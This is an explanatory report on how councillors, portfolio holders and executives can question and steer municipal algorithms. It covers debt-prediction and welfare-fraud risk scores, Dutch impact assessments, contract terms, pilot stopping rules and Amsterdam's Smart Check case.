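Better information from suppliers will help only leaders who know what to ask for and what they can do with the answer. Leaders therefore need to understand what a tool can and cannot do, whom it may affect, and what powers they have to change or stop it.

Das and colleagues put less weight on understanding the tool itself. They think a good debate requires councillors to be able to see a proposal's effects on society, know how they could intervene, and know who is responsible for the consequences. But a councillor who mistakes a risk score for a fact about a person won't see why its effects need discussing, so councillors first need a little knowledge of the technology.

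### How much does each leader need to know?

The most useful thing to know about a predictive tool is how it applies patterns found in groups to individuals. The Raad voor het Openbaar Bestuur (ROB) gives the example of a municipality that records which residents own a dog, which is administrative data about individuals. Analysts can combine such records to find out what dog owners have in common, which is statistical data about a group. A risk score then uses the group pattern to pick out residents who resemble dog owners, including some who have never owned a dog. The ROB warns that mistakes become more likely at this step, and that a correlation doesn't show what causes what.

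A **councillor** needs to know little more than this about the technology, but much more about the people affected: who will get a letter or a visit because of the tool, how often that will be a mistake, and how hard the mistake will be to put right. Speaking for those residents is a large part of the job. Councillors also need to know their own powers. A councillor who doesn't realise the council can set conditions on the use of data may worry about a project for months without acting.

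A **portfolio holder**, meaning the alderman or cabinet member responsible for a subject, must be able to explain the particular tool because the council will question them about it. They should know which details matter most, how the tool compares with the old routine and what alternatives the executive considered. The ROB cites a national guideline that public bodies should in principle avoid algorithms too complex to explain in plain language. By that standard, portfolio holders shouldn't defend a tool to the council if the department can't explain it to them.

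A **chief executive** needs to know which systems the organisation uses, who tests each one, and whether that person feels free to report bad news, but can do without the details of most models. They also need to know in detail who may decide what. The ROB describes a "problem of many hands", in which some people choose the variables, others write the code or supply the data, and nobody answers for the whole. These people often work in different departments, so someone at the top has to divide the responsibility between them. The effects on staff matter too, because a caseworker with ten minutes per case will rarely look beyond the score.

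### Five steps, applied to youth care

Das and colleagues offer councillors a method for preparing a debate or reviewing a project already running. Councillors state the goal, find the available controls, map the effects, work out how each control would change those effects, and then make a political choice. One of the examples is using data to predict which families will need youth care.

The method starts with the policy goal, because technology is only a means to it. Under the Dutch Youth Act, municipalities should prevent problems, notice them early and deal with a family's various problems together, but the Act doesn't prescribe how. A municipality could draw up risk profiles of families from care workers' notes on diagnoses, treatment and debts. It could add the parents' age, education and work experience, and even the average energy use in their neighbourhood.

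Councillors should then ask whether something else would serve the goal equally well. In this case, the obvious alternative is to pay for more help. Youth care already had waiting lists, and the families with the most serious problems often got help too late or not at all. Without more help, a model that finds more families would make the queue longer.

**The controls.** Some things are fixed, such as the Youth Act and the regional arrangements for buying care. Within those limits, Das and colleagues distinguish six kinds of control:

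- *Rights:* whether families can see their data, find out what happens to it and get reasons for a decision based on it.
- *Rules:* which data the municipality may collect, what it may use algorithms for, and what may happen with the results.
- *Initiative and development:* whether the municipality builds and runs the tool itself or leaves this to an outside party, which may be very undesirable with such sensitive data.
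- *Money:* the total budget, and the demands that the municipality makes when it buys care. It can't control how an individual care worker spends their share.
- *Organisation and procedures:* a desk for questions, an ombudsman for complaints, quality checks and a way to correct mistakes.
- *Supervision and enforcement:* what the council will hear and when, and how the municipality will record whether the policy works and has side effects.

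Eindhoven used several of these controls for its smart lampposts. The city chose to own the physical infrastructure and let companies manage the network, but it secured the right to see at any time what happens to the data.

**The effects.** Early help could make children safer and save money. But the municipality would collect very sensitive details about families, and a risk profile could stigmatise them or lead to discrimination. Critics also think using such a system means treating parents with distrust. Care workers might need new skills and might lose some freedom to judge cases themselves.

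**The effect of each control.** Understanding what each control does is the hardest step, and the youth care example gives the least detail on it. Das and colleagues mostly raise questions of value, such as how much stigma is acceptable for the sake of children's safety, and don't discuss the six controls one by one. They do suggest that a council could keep origin, ethnicity, religion and education out of the risk analysis. However, a neighbourhood's income or energy use can partly stand in for those details, so a ban might achieve less than councillors hope. A ban could even hide discrimination, because an analyst who doesn't know which families belong to which group can't compare how often the model is wrong about each group. A council that wants to limit discrimination would therefore need both a rule about the data and a regular report on the results.

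Councillors decide which effects they want, which they can accept and which they can't. They could allow the model on condition that officials respond to a high score only by talking with the family, and never discuss the family without its knowledge. Officials in the Hart van Brabant region did something similar when they met representatives of the families that the data had picked out and discussed what would help. A different majority might forbid the model altogether, and the method is compatible with either decision.

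### Questions to ask, and answers to distrust

The ROB has a more direct tool, a list of 25 questions for politicians. Six are about collecting data, ten about analysing it and nine about using the results.

The questions on *collection* cover purpose, legality and security. Purpose comes first because it provides the standard for judging the project later. Analysts often prefer to gather a lot of data and then look for patterns, so the purpose can change. The ROB wants organisations to account for any change.

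The questions on *analysis* cover whether the data are correct and free of bias, who is responsible, and whether the benefits outweigh the loss of rights and freedoms. They also distinguish accessibility, which means an outside inspector can test the code, data and thresholds, from explainability, which means the organisation can tell people in ordinary language how it reached a result. An audit office needs access, but most councillors will find an explanation more useful.

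The questions on *use* cover whether staff realise how much software influences their decisions, which errors are tolerable, and whether residents benefit from the data.

The table lists eight of the questions in shortened form, with invented answers from a portfolio holder in the fictional municipality with 10,000 benefit recipients.

| Question | Good answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Collection:* When will we have solved the problem? | The model has to find at least 150 errors in 1,000 checks. Random checks would find about 50. | It will make our checks smarter. |
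| *Collection:* Did we obtain the data lawfully? | It all comes from our benefit files, which we may use for these checks. We left out water bills because we had no legal basis. | We comply with data protection law. |
| *Analysis:* Could the data put any group at a disadvantage? | Yes. The model wrongly flags 15.8% of people born abroad and 5.9% of everyone else. Another version wrongly flags about 8% of each and finds ten fewer errors. | The model doesn't use nationality. |
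| *Analysis:* Who is responsible for harmful effects? | I answer to you. The head of benefits answers for how staff use the scores, and the supplier has 30 days to correct a fault. | The department, IT and the supplier share responsibility. |
| *Analysis:* Can you explain the results in plain language? | Irregular income and late forms raise a score most. Here are two example cases. | It weighs dozens of factors in a complex way. |
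| *Use:* Can residents reach a person who can reconsider? | Two caseworkers handle objections. In the pilot they overturned 40 of 90 flags. | There is always a human in the loop. |
| *Use:* Which errors are tolerable? | No group's rate of wrong flags may exceed one and a half times another's. This version fails, so we won't start yet. | Every error is one too many. |
| *Use:* Can residents influence the policy? | A panel of benefit recipients saw the list of data in March. We dropped one item at their request and kept another, for reasons I can give you. | The information is on our website. |

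Most of the evasive answers could be true. For example, the model may well ignore nationality and still flag people born abroad nearly three times as often. "Every error is one too many" commits the portfolio holder to nothing, although it seems stricter than the answer beside it. The good answers contain a figure, a name or a date that a councillor can check a year later.

Some of the ROB's questions are worded in a way that makes them easy to evade. One asks whether the data are well protected, and a portfolio holder can simply say yes. A councillor would do better to ask how the portfolio holder knows this. The ROB's twenty-five questions are also too many for one committee meeting, and a pothole dashboard needs only a few of them.

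### Is knowledge enough?

A councillor can have the right figures and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) invited all 2,445 Danish city councillors to an online survey, and 954 took part. The researchers first asked how strongly the councillors preferred public or private providers of public services. Later they showed some of them a small table with made-up numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied parents at two schools, and asked which school did better. Others got similar figures about road maintenance. The satisfaction rates were 84% and 75%, so there was only one right answer, but the councillors had to work out the percentages themselves.

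When the table called the providers A and B, between 73% and 77% of councillors chose correctly, and their political views made no clear difference. When the labels were "public" and "private", an estimated 84% to 98% of councillors whose views best fitted the figures chose correctly, compared with 38% to 61% of those whose views conflicted with them most. There was no "don't know" option, so some of the groups with conflicting views did worse than random guessing would have. The pattern was statistically clear in three of the four comparisons.

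More evidence did not solve the problem, because it mainly helped councillors who already agreed with it. In another experiment, councillors compared two rehabilitation providers using results for one, three or five types of injury, all of which favoured the same provider. When the private provider did better, the gap between councillors who liked that conclusion most and least grew from 28 to 50 percentage points as the evidence increased. The gap also grew when the public provider did better, but that increase could easily have been chance.

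Christensen and Moynihan tested whether it helps to make people justify their answers, something politicians are used to doing. They showed similar tables about care for the elderly to 889 Danish councillors and 2,109 members of the public. Some respondents learned beforehand that they would have to defend their answer to someone who disagreed.

| Estimated share who answered correctly | Figures conflict most with their views | Figures fit their views best |
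|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no justification | 57% | 92% |
| Councillors, justification | 44% | 98% |
| Public, no justification | 32% | 83% |
| Public, justification | 47% | 81% |

Having to justify their answers made councillors more biased, whereas it seems to have made the public less biased, although the result for the public is statistically weak. Laziness is unlikely to explain the councillors' result, because in a separate experiment with 718 councillors, those who had to justify their answer spent about a fifth longer reading the figures.

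The effect appeared among experienced councillors but not newly elected ones. When the figures were inconvenient, experienced councillors more often argued from other considerations, such as fairness or staff training. Christensen and Moynihan suspect that politicians learn on the job to defend a position, but they explored this only after the fact.

These results need some caution. The councillors in both studies probably answered the same survey in late 2014, so the second study does not independently confirm the first. They were also judging made-up figures quickly, with nothing at stake, on one of the most contested issues in Danish local politics, and none of them read a report on a risk score. Still, a councillor who campaigned against benefit fraud and a colleague who campaigned against profiling might read the same table of wrong flags very differently.

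American evidence is more encouraging. In Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, researchers describe their experiment with 232 elected local officials. Some officials read strong evidence for a policy, drawn from several large studies, and others read weak evidence, such as a single news story. The policies included rent control, cash assistance and a policing strategy. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it. Ideology still played some part, since conservatives found even strong evidence on cash assistance less convincing.

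The Danish and American findings can both be right. The Americans read a summary of the research findings and then gave their opinion of a policy. The Danes had to work out for themselves what the numbers meant, which left more room for their preferences. A council could therefore ask officials to report percentages instead of raw counts, and to state the conclusion plainly. About a quarter of Danish councillors got the answer wrong even when the labels were neutral, so this would probably help regardless of politics. Councillors could also agree on an acceptable rate of wrong flags before they see the results. None of these experiments tested this step, but it would make the standard harder to change afterwards.

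Staff can also be selective about when they follow a score. Researchers gave people a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Participants were no more inclined to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers did not find this pattern when they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and thought the scandal might have made officials more alert to discrimination.

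Having a person make the final decision does not guarantee fairness. Staff might overrule a high score for one resident and accept the same score for another. Managers can check for this by recording how often staff overrule the scores for each group of residents.

### Training, and who should get it

In England, the ministry's training for councillors was still only an idea in July 2026. MHCLG Digital also mentions possible training to accompany Local Transcribe, a transcription tool the ministry is building to reduce paperwork for front-line staff. The authorities at the ministry's sessions wanted usable tools and a chance to learn from each other, and had little interest in more theory. The Local Government Association's planned AI playbook is meant to help by letting authorities assess their own progress and compare examples.

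In the Netherlands, some of the practical help is for staff, such as De Ethische Data Assistent (the ethical data assistant), which the ROB says helps analysts, project managers and policymakers recognise ethical problems in data projects. For councillors, Das and colleagues suggest holding information evenings about a concrete case and inviting residents, an expert and somebody from another municipality with experience to share. They also suggest that the municipalities' association could support these evenings, because so many councillors want the information.

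Councillors who tried the five steps in the focus groups said that the method took effort but gave them something to rely on. A focus group can't show whether participants ask better questions afterwards, even if they enjoyed the session and found it useful. One councillor did change his mind about smart doorbells, which is encouraging, but that is a single example from one evening.

A stricter evaluation would not be expensive. An authority could train half of its councillors in the spring and the other half in the autumn. Between the two sessions, it could give both halves a report on a risk score that leaves out the error rates, and compare how many in each half notice. It could also draw on the Danish experiments by including a result that some councillors would dislike, to see who reads it correctly.

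Councils can either train every member or pay for expert staff or advisers. The case for training everyone is that councillors vote, and an adviser can't tell them how much unequal treatment to accept. Data-driven tools also turn up in every policy area, so members who specialise in youth care or roads will come across them too. And a councillor who doesn't recognise a political choice won't think to ask the expert about it.

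However, councillors are short of time and don't stay in office forever. In Christensen and Moynihan's survey, 39% of the councillors had first won a seat only a year earlier, so an authority that trained everyone once would soon have to repeat the training. An evening course also won't enable anyone to test a supplier's model. A statistician can do that, and can follow the same system for years. But councillors may leave the political judgement to the statistician too, and small municipalities may not be able to afford one.

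Besides the evenings, Das and colleagues propose an independent digital advisory council, modelled on the panels that advise many Dutch municipalities on social support. It would examine the social impact of plans that involve digital technology, and advise both the executive and the municipal council.

A combination like this seems right, with most of the training kept short and focused on the systems' effects and the council's powers. Every councillor could learn in one evening what a wrong flag is and what the council can do about it. The expert's time is better spent on the few systems that can seriously harm somebody. However, if the proposed panel helps the executive shape a plan, it may find it awkward to criticise that plan in front of the council later. For the most sensitive systems, the council would be safer with an adviser it chooses and pays itself, perhaps jointly with neighbouring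 councils.

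## Where in the policy cycle can they step in earlier?

Even a councillor who knows what to ask can do little once the municipality has signed a contract and staff are used to the software. An invented proposal shows how the choices narrow. A municipality with 40,000 households wants to help people before their debts become unmanageable. A company offers a tool that combines rent, energy and benefit data to predict which households will have serious debts within a year. Debt counsellors would phone the households with the highest scores and offer help. The score determines who gets a call, which makes that step ADM. However, a counsellor decides what help to offer, and residents can refuse it.

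| Stage | Still open | Who can decide | What they should receive | Costly to change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Whether the municipality needs to find more people in debt or hire more counsellors | Council and portfolio holder | One page on the problem, written before any sales demonstration | The definition of the problem |
| Designing | The exact goal, the data, the alternatives and what follows a high score | Portfolio holder and director, within the council's limits | Answers about the purpose, and at least two options | Agreements to share data, and a model built around one goal |
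| Deciding | Whether to go ahead, with what money and on what conditions | Council for limits and money, executive for the contract | A council proposal with the impact assessment and main contract terms | The contract |
| Carrying out | Cut-offs, working instructions and whether to expand | Senior managers, or the portfolio holder if the tool breaks a limit | Pilot results next to the stopping rules | Working routines, and skills that staff lose |
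| Evaluating | Whether the results justify the cost and the intrusion | Council, with help from the local audit office | A comparison with the old way of working | Gaps in the figures, if nobody recorded how the old way performed |
| Ending or changing | Whether to stop, replace or extend the tool | Executive, and the council for any new purpose | An exit plan, or a proposal for the new use | The spread of data that others already hold |

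If the company offers a free trial, though, the department may be phoning residents before anyone has made a formal decision. Leaders then have to settle the earlier questions while the tool is in use.

### Before there is a tool

Suppose people in this municipality already wait four months for a debt counsellor. As in youth care, the same money might do more good spent on extra staff, in this case two more counsellors. At this stage, councillors can raise that point in one evening's debate. Once a department has watched a sales demonstration and applied for a grant, the debate is more likely to be about which tool to buy.

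A council can also set limits before it considers any particular tool, by adopting a policy on data and algorithms. The council of Beuningen, a Dutch municipality, did so on 3 June 2025. Gemeente Beuningen's *AI- en Algoritmebeleid 2025* (2025) always gives a person final responsibility for a decision and requires staff to carry out an ethical impact analysis for every AI application. The analysis form has 25 items and also covers simple algorithms that don't learn from data.

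Councillors have no part in the procedure after they adopt the policy. The employee who fills in the form shares it with the privacy team and the information manager, and together they work out what is possible. In the last item on the form, the employee explains how they will deal with the ethical problems so that the project can still go ahead. The policy mentions crime prediction and chatbots as possible uses of AI and requires the same form for both, although a mistake in crime prediction could do far more harm.

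For the debt tool, a council would benefit more from a policy listing which uses need its consent and which data nobody may use. The policy could also forbid staff to give fraud investigators information collected for debt counselling. Councillors can decide all this without knowing anything about a specific product.

The council also needs to settle at this stage who will answer for the tool. Das and colleagues suggest one alderman for all digital technology. For a single system, it seems clearer to make the alderman for debt policy responsible, while the digital alderman keeps the list of systems and maintains the common rules. The debt alderman then can't refer councillors to a colleague when they ask about the tool's errors.

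### Purpose before technology

In the design stage, an impact assessment can help leaders think through a proposal in a fixed order. One example is the Dutch *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (IAMA), or Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment. Utrecht University developed it for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021 and updated it in February 2026. According to *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026), an announcement on the government website Digital Government, the new version is simpler and covers the assessment that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

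Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026), in *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, divide the questions into five parts:

1. **Why?** The problem, the goal, the public values at stake, the legal basis, who is responsible and how the organisation could get out again.
2. **What?** The type of algorithm, the alternatives, the data and how good the results have to be.
3. **How?** What staff do with the results, whether they can depart from them, how residents can report a problem and what the tool does to the people affected.
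4. **Human rights.** Which rights the tool affects, how seriously, and whether it is effective and necessary enough to justify that.
5. **Closing.** A weighing of the interests, advice on whether to use the tool and on what conditions, and a list of the remaining risks.

The team has to discuss the "why" questions before the technical ones, because the technical answers depend on them. Nobody can say whether the debt tool is accurate enough, for example, without knowing what it has to achieve. The accompanying guide, *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), recommends a goal that is specific and, where possible, has a number in it. A councillor can check a goal like "helping 100 more households a year to agree a payment plan before a creditor goes to court", whereas "preventing debt" is too vague. Most projects have several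 goals, so the team should also rank them. The council should know before it votes whether saving money ranks above helping people.

#### Who should answer the first part?

The first version of the assessment, translated into English as the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), suggests participants for each question. It lists the commissioning client and the project leader for the questions about the problem and the goal, and the client, management and a lawyer for the question about public values. The current table of suggested participants still includes the client but not management. Neither version lists aldermen or councillors, though both lists are only guidance.

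In the current version, the core team consists of a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer. The person with political or managerial responsibility is required to take part only at the end, to decide on the team's advice and accept or reject the remaining risks. By then, the team has already settled what the tool is for.

For the debt tool, the alderman and the director of social services should therefore answer the first part before the team starts on the second. The data scientist should attend to say what is feasible, but shouldn't have to choose the goal. The alderman could then send the answers to a council committee while the design is still open. The first part needn't take long, since Gerards and colleagues suggest a single two-hour session for the first two parts.

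The alderman should also answer the question about an exit strategy. Gerards and colleagues include this question because an organisation can become so committed to a project that stopping no longer seems possible. An outline is enough at this point. In the example, it could say that counsellors will keep taking reports of rent arrears from landlords, so that they can still find people if the tool is withdrawn.

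#### What happened when organisations tried it

*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 trials of the first version of FRAIA with Dutch public bodies, about half of them municipal. Participants who had been sceptical were positive afterwards, mainly because they heard how colleagues from other professions looked at the same tool. But the people who started the process in their organisations were chief information officers, privacy advisers, data ethicists and others in similar roles. Politicians and heads of policy departments do not appear among them.

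Some organisations hadn't considered why they were doing the assessment. Straatman and colleagues advise settling beforehand who orders it, who receives it and which decision it will inform. They also found that an assessment can guide the design of a new project, but shortly before launch it mostly helps leaders decide whether to go ahead.

Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) later examined ten completed assessments from five public bodies, also using the first version. Four were thorough. In three, it was unclear what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve. Interviewees said that their organisation had hardly discussed this question before the assessment, by which time the algorithm already existed. In six, the answers did not explain who would be responsible once the algorithm was finished.

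The sample is small, and the ministry had invited dozens of organisations, so those that took part may have been unusually confident about their work. Blijden and colleagues also judged only whether the answers were consistent and addressed the questions. They could not tell whether the answers were true, so a thorough assessment could still describe a bad tool. The new version of the form came out too late for them to study. Shortening the form is unlikely to bring the discussion of purpose forward, though, so somebody with authority has to put it on the agenda earlier.

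Councillors shouldn't treat a completed IAMA as a reason to approve a project. As Straatman and colleagues point out, a bad outcome from the assessment is a reason to change or stop a project, but a good one doesn't mean it should go ahead.

An advisory board can also be most useful at this stage. The digital advisory council that Das and colleagues propose could compare the debt tool with a simple rule, such as phoning every tenant whose landlord reports two months of arrears. If the board includes people who have been in debt, they may know that many people in debt don't answer calls from unknown numbers. This is more useful for a municipality to learn before it pays for a tool that produces a list of people to phone.

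### The vote and the contract

By the time a proposal reaches the full council, councillors need to see in a few lines what the technology would change. Das and colleagues' idea of a standard paragraph on digital effects suits this stage. For the debt tool, it might read:

> The tool would process rent, energy and benefit data on all 40,000 households to phone 600 of them a year. The supplier expects 240 of those 600 to accept help. The council could instead phone tenants whose landlord reports two months of arrears, which requires data on about 900 households. It can choose either option, exclude the benefit data, or forbid any use of the scores outside debt counselling.

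A councillor can read this in half a minute and see that one option involves data on more than forty times as many households. But the paragraph is only as reliable as its figures, and 240 is the supplier's own estimate.

The council can therefore attach conditions to the money. If the tool costs €400,000 over four years, the council could release €60,000 for a six-month pilot and hold back the rest until it has voted on the results. The conditions should cover use as well as payment, because the council can't stop a free extension like the one in Denver by withholding money.

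#### What English authorities should settle before they buy

English authorities can use a guide to buying AI that the Local Government Association published in April 2025 with the London Office of Technology and Innovation and the national regulators for equality and data protection. It covers systems that could have a significant impact on residents or that influence policies and services. Local Government Lawyer's *LGA publishes guide to procuring AI* summarises what an authority should work out:

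- whether the product is likely to benefit staff or residents, without unlawful discrimination
- what evidence it will need in order to report on the actual benefits after the purchase
- which specialists in purchasing, equality and data protection should be involved, as early as possible.

The equality questions follow from public authorities' legal duty to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. Courts have indicated that it is good practice to record how an authority did this, so a cabinet member has a practical reason to want the answers in writing.

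The guide has separate questions for commissioners and project managers, purchasing officers, bidders and the people who manage the contract, but no separate set for politicians or chief executives. Yet the Dutch assessment starts with the same question of purpose, which is whether a product is worth having and for whom. In an English version of the debt case, the cabinet member should approve the answers before the authority invites bids. Companies base their bids on the published requirements, so an authority that later changes them substantially may have to restart the purchase.

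The practical guidance and assessment template that the ministry was funding in 2026 could save authorities a lot of duplicated work, but a cabinet member would still have to decide which benefits are worth which risks.

#### Terms for the debt tool

Most of the leaders' earlier choices will have little force unless they end up in the contract. For the debt tool, the municipality could require the following:

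- The supplier reports twice a year how often the tool selects households that turn out not to need help, broken down by group, and the municipality may publish the figures.
- The supplier may not add features or replace the model without written consent.
- The municipality can leave after the pilot without a penalty, and the supplier then deletes the data.
- The supplier's developers take part in the impact assessment, and the price includes their time. In the Dutch trials, developers helped organisations understand the algorithm, but several said that they would have to charge for the extra hours.

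Dutch municipalities can also refer to NTA 8047, a technical agreement on managing bias and discrimination in profiling algorithms, which Digital Government announced in July 2026. A small municipality probably can't write its own test for bias, but it can ask for a shared standard to be met.

### A pilot that can fail

A pilot gives leaders another chance to say no, if they decide beforehand which results would make them stop the project. New York had no such threshold for its chatbot.

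In the debt pilot, counsellors could phone 300 households from the tool's list and 300 from the landlords' list, without knowing which list a household came from. The council sets two stopping rules in advance. The portfolio holder must halt the pilot at once if anybody uses the scores for anything other than offering help. The council will drop the tool unless the number of households accepting help is at least 30 higher on the tool's list than on the landlords' list.

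Suppose that after six months, 84 households from the tool's list have accepted help, compared with 72 from the landlords' list. The difference of 12 could easily be due to chance, so the municipality stops. Without the rule, the project team could have truthfully reported that the tool had reached 84 families in need, and few councillors would have wanted to vote against the tool.

The council can base such rules on the answers to two questions in the impact assessment. Gerards and colleagues ask when an algorithm's quality is good enough, and when and on what basis the organisation will judge whether its use is a success. If the portfolio holder answers with figures, the council can copy them into its decision.

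Whether people accept help is an imperfect measure, because the aim is to prevent debts and six months is too short to see whether that has happened. A longer pilot would give a better answer, but it would also give staff more time to become dependent on the tool, and they might stop taking reports from landlords. Gerards and colleagues also ask whether an algorithm could erode the knowledge and skills of the staff who use it. Managers should consider this before they move everyone to the new routine.

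### After the launch

If the tool passes the pilot, the council should set a review date when it releases the rest of the money, early enough that it can still end the contract. For example, if the contract renews automatically in January and the municipality has to give notice by September, the council should see the evaluation in the spring, because a review in November would come too late.

The evaluation also needs something to compare the tool with. The municipality could keep using the landlords' list for some of its calls throughout the contract. If it drops that list on the first day, nobody will be able to say two years later whether the tool was any better.

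By then, other departments may want the scores. The housing department might want to see them before offering someone a flat. This is a small technical change, but a score meant to help people would now make it harder for them to find a home. A new purpose should go back to the start of the cycle, with its own answers to the "why" questions and its own vote, even if the municipality doesn't have to buy anything.

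### Which systems should a council see?

A council can't go through all this for every tool, so it needs a way to sort them. Yet most of the organisations Blijden and colleagues interviewed had no clear internal rule for when to start an impact assessment, and decided case by case. All the participants in the earlier trials wanted a quick scan to check whether they needed the full procedure.

The IAMA offers a starting point. Gerards and colleagues use a definition from the guidelines for the national algorithm register, in which an algorithm is "impactful" if it has direct legal consequences for people or organisations, or influences how the government categorises a person or group. This is still rather broad for a council agenda, since software that sorts residents' complaints by neighbourhood might qualify. A council could therefore use the definition together with a question about harm:

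- *Impact:* Does this use have direct legal consequences for somebody, or influence how the municipality categorises a person or group?
- *Harm:* Could somebody lose income, care, a home or control over sensitive information before anyone notices and corrects the problem?

If both answers are yes, the council sets the limits before the system is first used. If there is impact but little risk of serious harm, the portfolio holder decides, and the council receives a list of these systems twice a year. Managers decide on all systems that have no impact in this sense. Doubtful cases go one level up.

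| Use | Impact | Serious harm | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing an internal staff meeting | No | Not relevant | Managers |
| Transcribing interviews about social care | Yes, because staff base their assessment partly on the text | Unlikely, if the social worker checks the draft while the conversation is still fresh | Portfolio holder |
| Predicting which households will fall into debt | Yes | Yes, if the scores leak or other departments use them | Council |
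| Scoring benefit recipients for fraud checks | Yes | Yes, if a wrong flag delays or stops a payment | Council |

The same transcription product can appear in two rows, because the rule sorts uses rather than products. Gerards and colleagues similarly advise describing the specific uses of general-purpose AI first, then considering how to prevent others. A transcription tool would move up to the council if the supplier added a feature that recommended how much care someone should get. It should also move up if managers found that social workers no longer had time to check the drafts, because the answer about harm depends on that check.

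The fraud score would go to the council even if a caseworker made every final decision, because people with a high score may have to hand over bank statements or wait longer for their money whatever the caseworker concludes. The rule applies whatever the tool costs and however it arrives, including as a free trial or a software update.

A department that wants to start quickly has a reason to answer "no" to both questions. Someone outside the department, such as the data protection officer, should therefore do the sorting and publish the answers, and the local audit office could check a few of them each year. A smaller municipality would probably have a manageable number of council debates. Beuningen had entered three algorithms in the national register by mid-2025, though registration was voluntary and the municipality may well have been using more.

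The rule would miss some failures. Tromsø's staff used ChatGPT to help write a report, not to categorise anyone, so managers would have decided whether to allow it themselves. Requiring someone to check the evidence in every council proposal, whether or not AI helped write it, would protect better against invented sources.

### Does steering early weaken a council?

Some people who want stronger councils distrust the idea of early involvement. Their objection appears in *Gezag van de Raad* (Nederlandse Vereniging voor Raadsleden, 2021), a report on 16 online discussions about the authority of Dutch councils. The report doesn't test the speakers' views, but the objection is serious.

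Geerten Boogaard, a professor of local government at Leiden University and a former councillor, compares the council to Gulliver, the giant tied down by the Lilliputians. Aldermen like to tell councillors that they should "steer at the front", stay out of the details and not do the alderman's job. Boogaard sees these remarks as political moves that keep the council at a distance, and says many councillors have come to believe them. In his view, a strong council decides for itself what to examine, when and how, and aldermen should always know that it might step in.

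Boogaard points out that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal came to light because members of parliament kept checking what had happened. He would also like to drop the term "framework-setting", which does not appear in the law on municipalities and suggests that a council shouldn't intervene in details or incidents along the way.

Suppose the council approves the debt tool with careful conditions, and a year later a resident complains that a counsellor called about debts while her employer was listening. The alderman can reply that the council agreed to phone calls and that the complaint is a matter of implementation. Councillors who voted for the tool may also be reluctant to admit that they overlooked something. They would have been freer to criticise it if the council had never voted on it.

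Marcel Boogers, a professor at the University of Twente who spoke in the same discussions, says that officials and the executive largely determine the council's agenda, which leaves councillors to approve or reject what they are given. He wants councils to put problems from society on the agenda themselves and set the executive to work on them. Another speaker, John Bijl, the director of the Periklesinstituut, sees the council as a political client that should lead the decision-making. Under both proposals, the council would get involved early and on its own initiative.

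Boogaard warns against letting councils steer only at the start of the policy cycle, but he doesn't argue that they should learn about plans late. A council that waits for complaints will have trouble especially with risk scores, because people often don't know that a score affected them. Setting limits early also gives councillors a standard for judging the results when they decide to intervene.

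The objection should still affect how a council writes its decisions. The sorting rule should determine which systems the executive *must* bring to the council, without restricting what councillors may ask for. A small group of councillors should be able to put any system on the agenda, including one that managers approved on their own. In the debt decision, the council could state that a debate will take place no later than the review date and that members can request the pilot figures at any time. Then, when the resident complains about the phone call, the alderman can't use the earlier vote to keep the subject off the agenda.

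## Does earlier involvement change the outcome?

Amsterdam took many of these steps with a welfare algorithm called Smart Check before the software scored a live application. The city carried out a human rights assessment, consulted welfare recipients, tested for bias and ran a pilot. An alderman stopped the project in November 2023. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* investigated the project with the city's cooperation and published their findings in 2025. The council had no say until after the alderman had decided, so the case is better evidence on early checks than on early political debate.

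### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit unannounced, which can delay payment. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city adviser's figures in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review story republished by the Pulitzer Center.

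The city wanted Smart Check to make the first selection, so that staff would investigate fewer people and find a problem more often. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep as many as 125 people out of debt collection. Developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 details, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

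Smart Check was a form of automated decision-making (ADM), but people still made the decisions. According to *Researchworthiness*, the machine-translated entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged case was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit.

The table combines the journalists' account with the city's own, on its research site openresearch.amsterdam.

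| When | Residents' representatives | Alderman and officials | City council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | Hear about the plan, two years after design began | Officials present it | No recorded role |
| March 2022 | Advise the city to stop | Officials remove age and some other details, then continue | No recorded role |
| March 2023 | Have withdrawn from the project | Officials prepare the pilot | Learns of the project |
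| November 2023 | No recorded role | The alderman stops the project | Hears the decision |
| February to April 2024 | Their council no longer exists | Present the evaluation | Holds a technical session, then agrees to stop |

The residents' representatives sat on the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. They argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everybody's data this way was disproportionate. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. Officials went ahead without asking the elected council to choose between the experts' view and that of the people who would be scored.

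Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, thought any plan combining an algorithm with fraud prevention deserved a debate. By the time she heard of Smart Check, the city had been working on it for years, and she felt the council was merely "being informed".

#### Which kind of fairness?

Officials had to decide what counted as equal treatment. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the original model that show how much depended on this choice. "Wrongly flagged" means the application did not need investigating.

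| Measure | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
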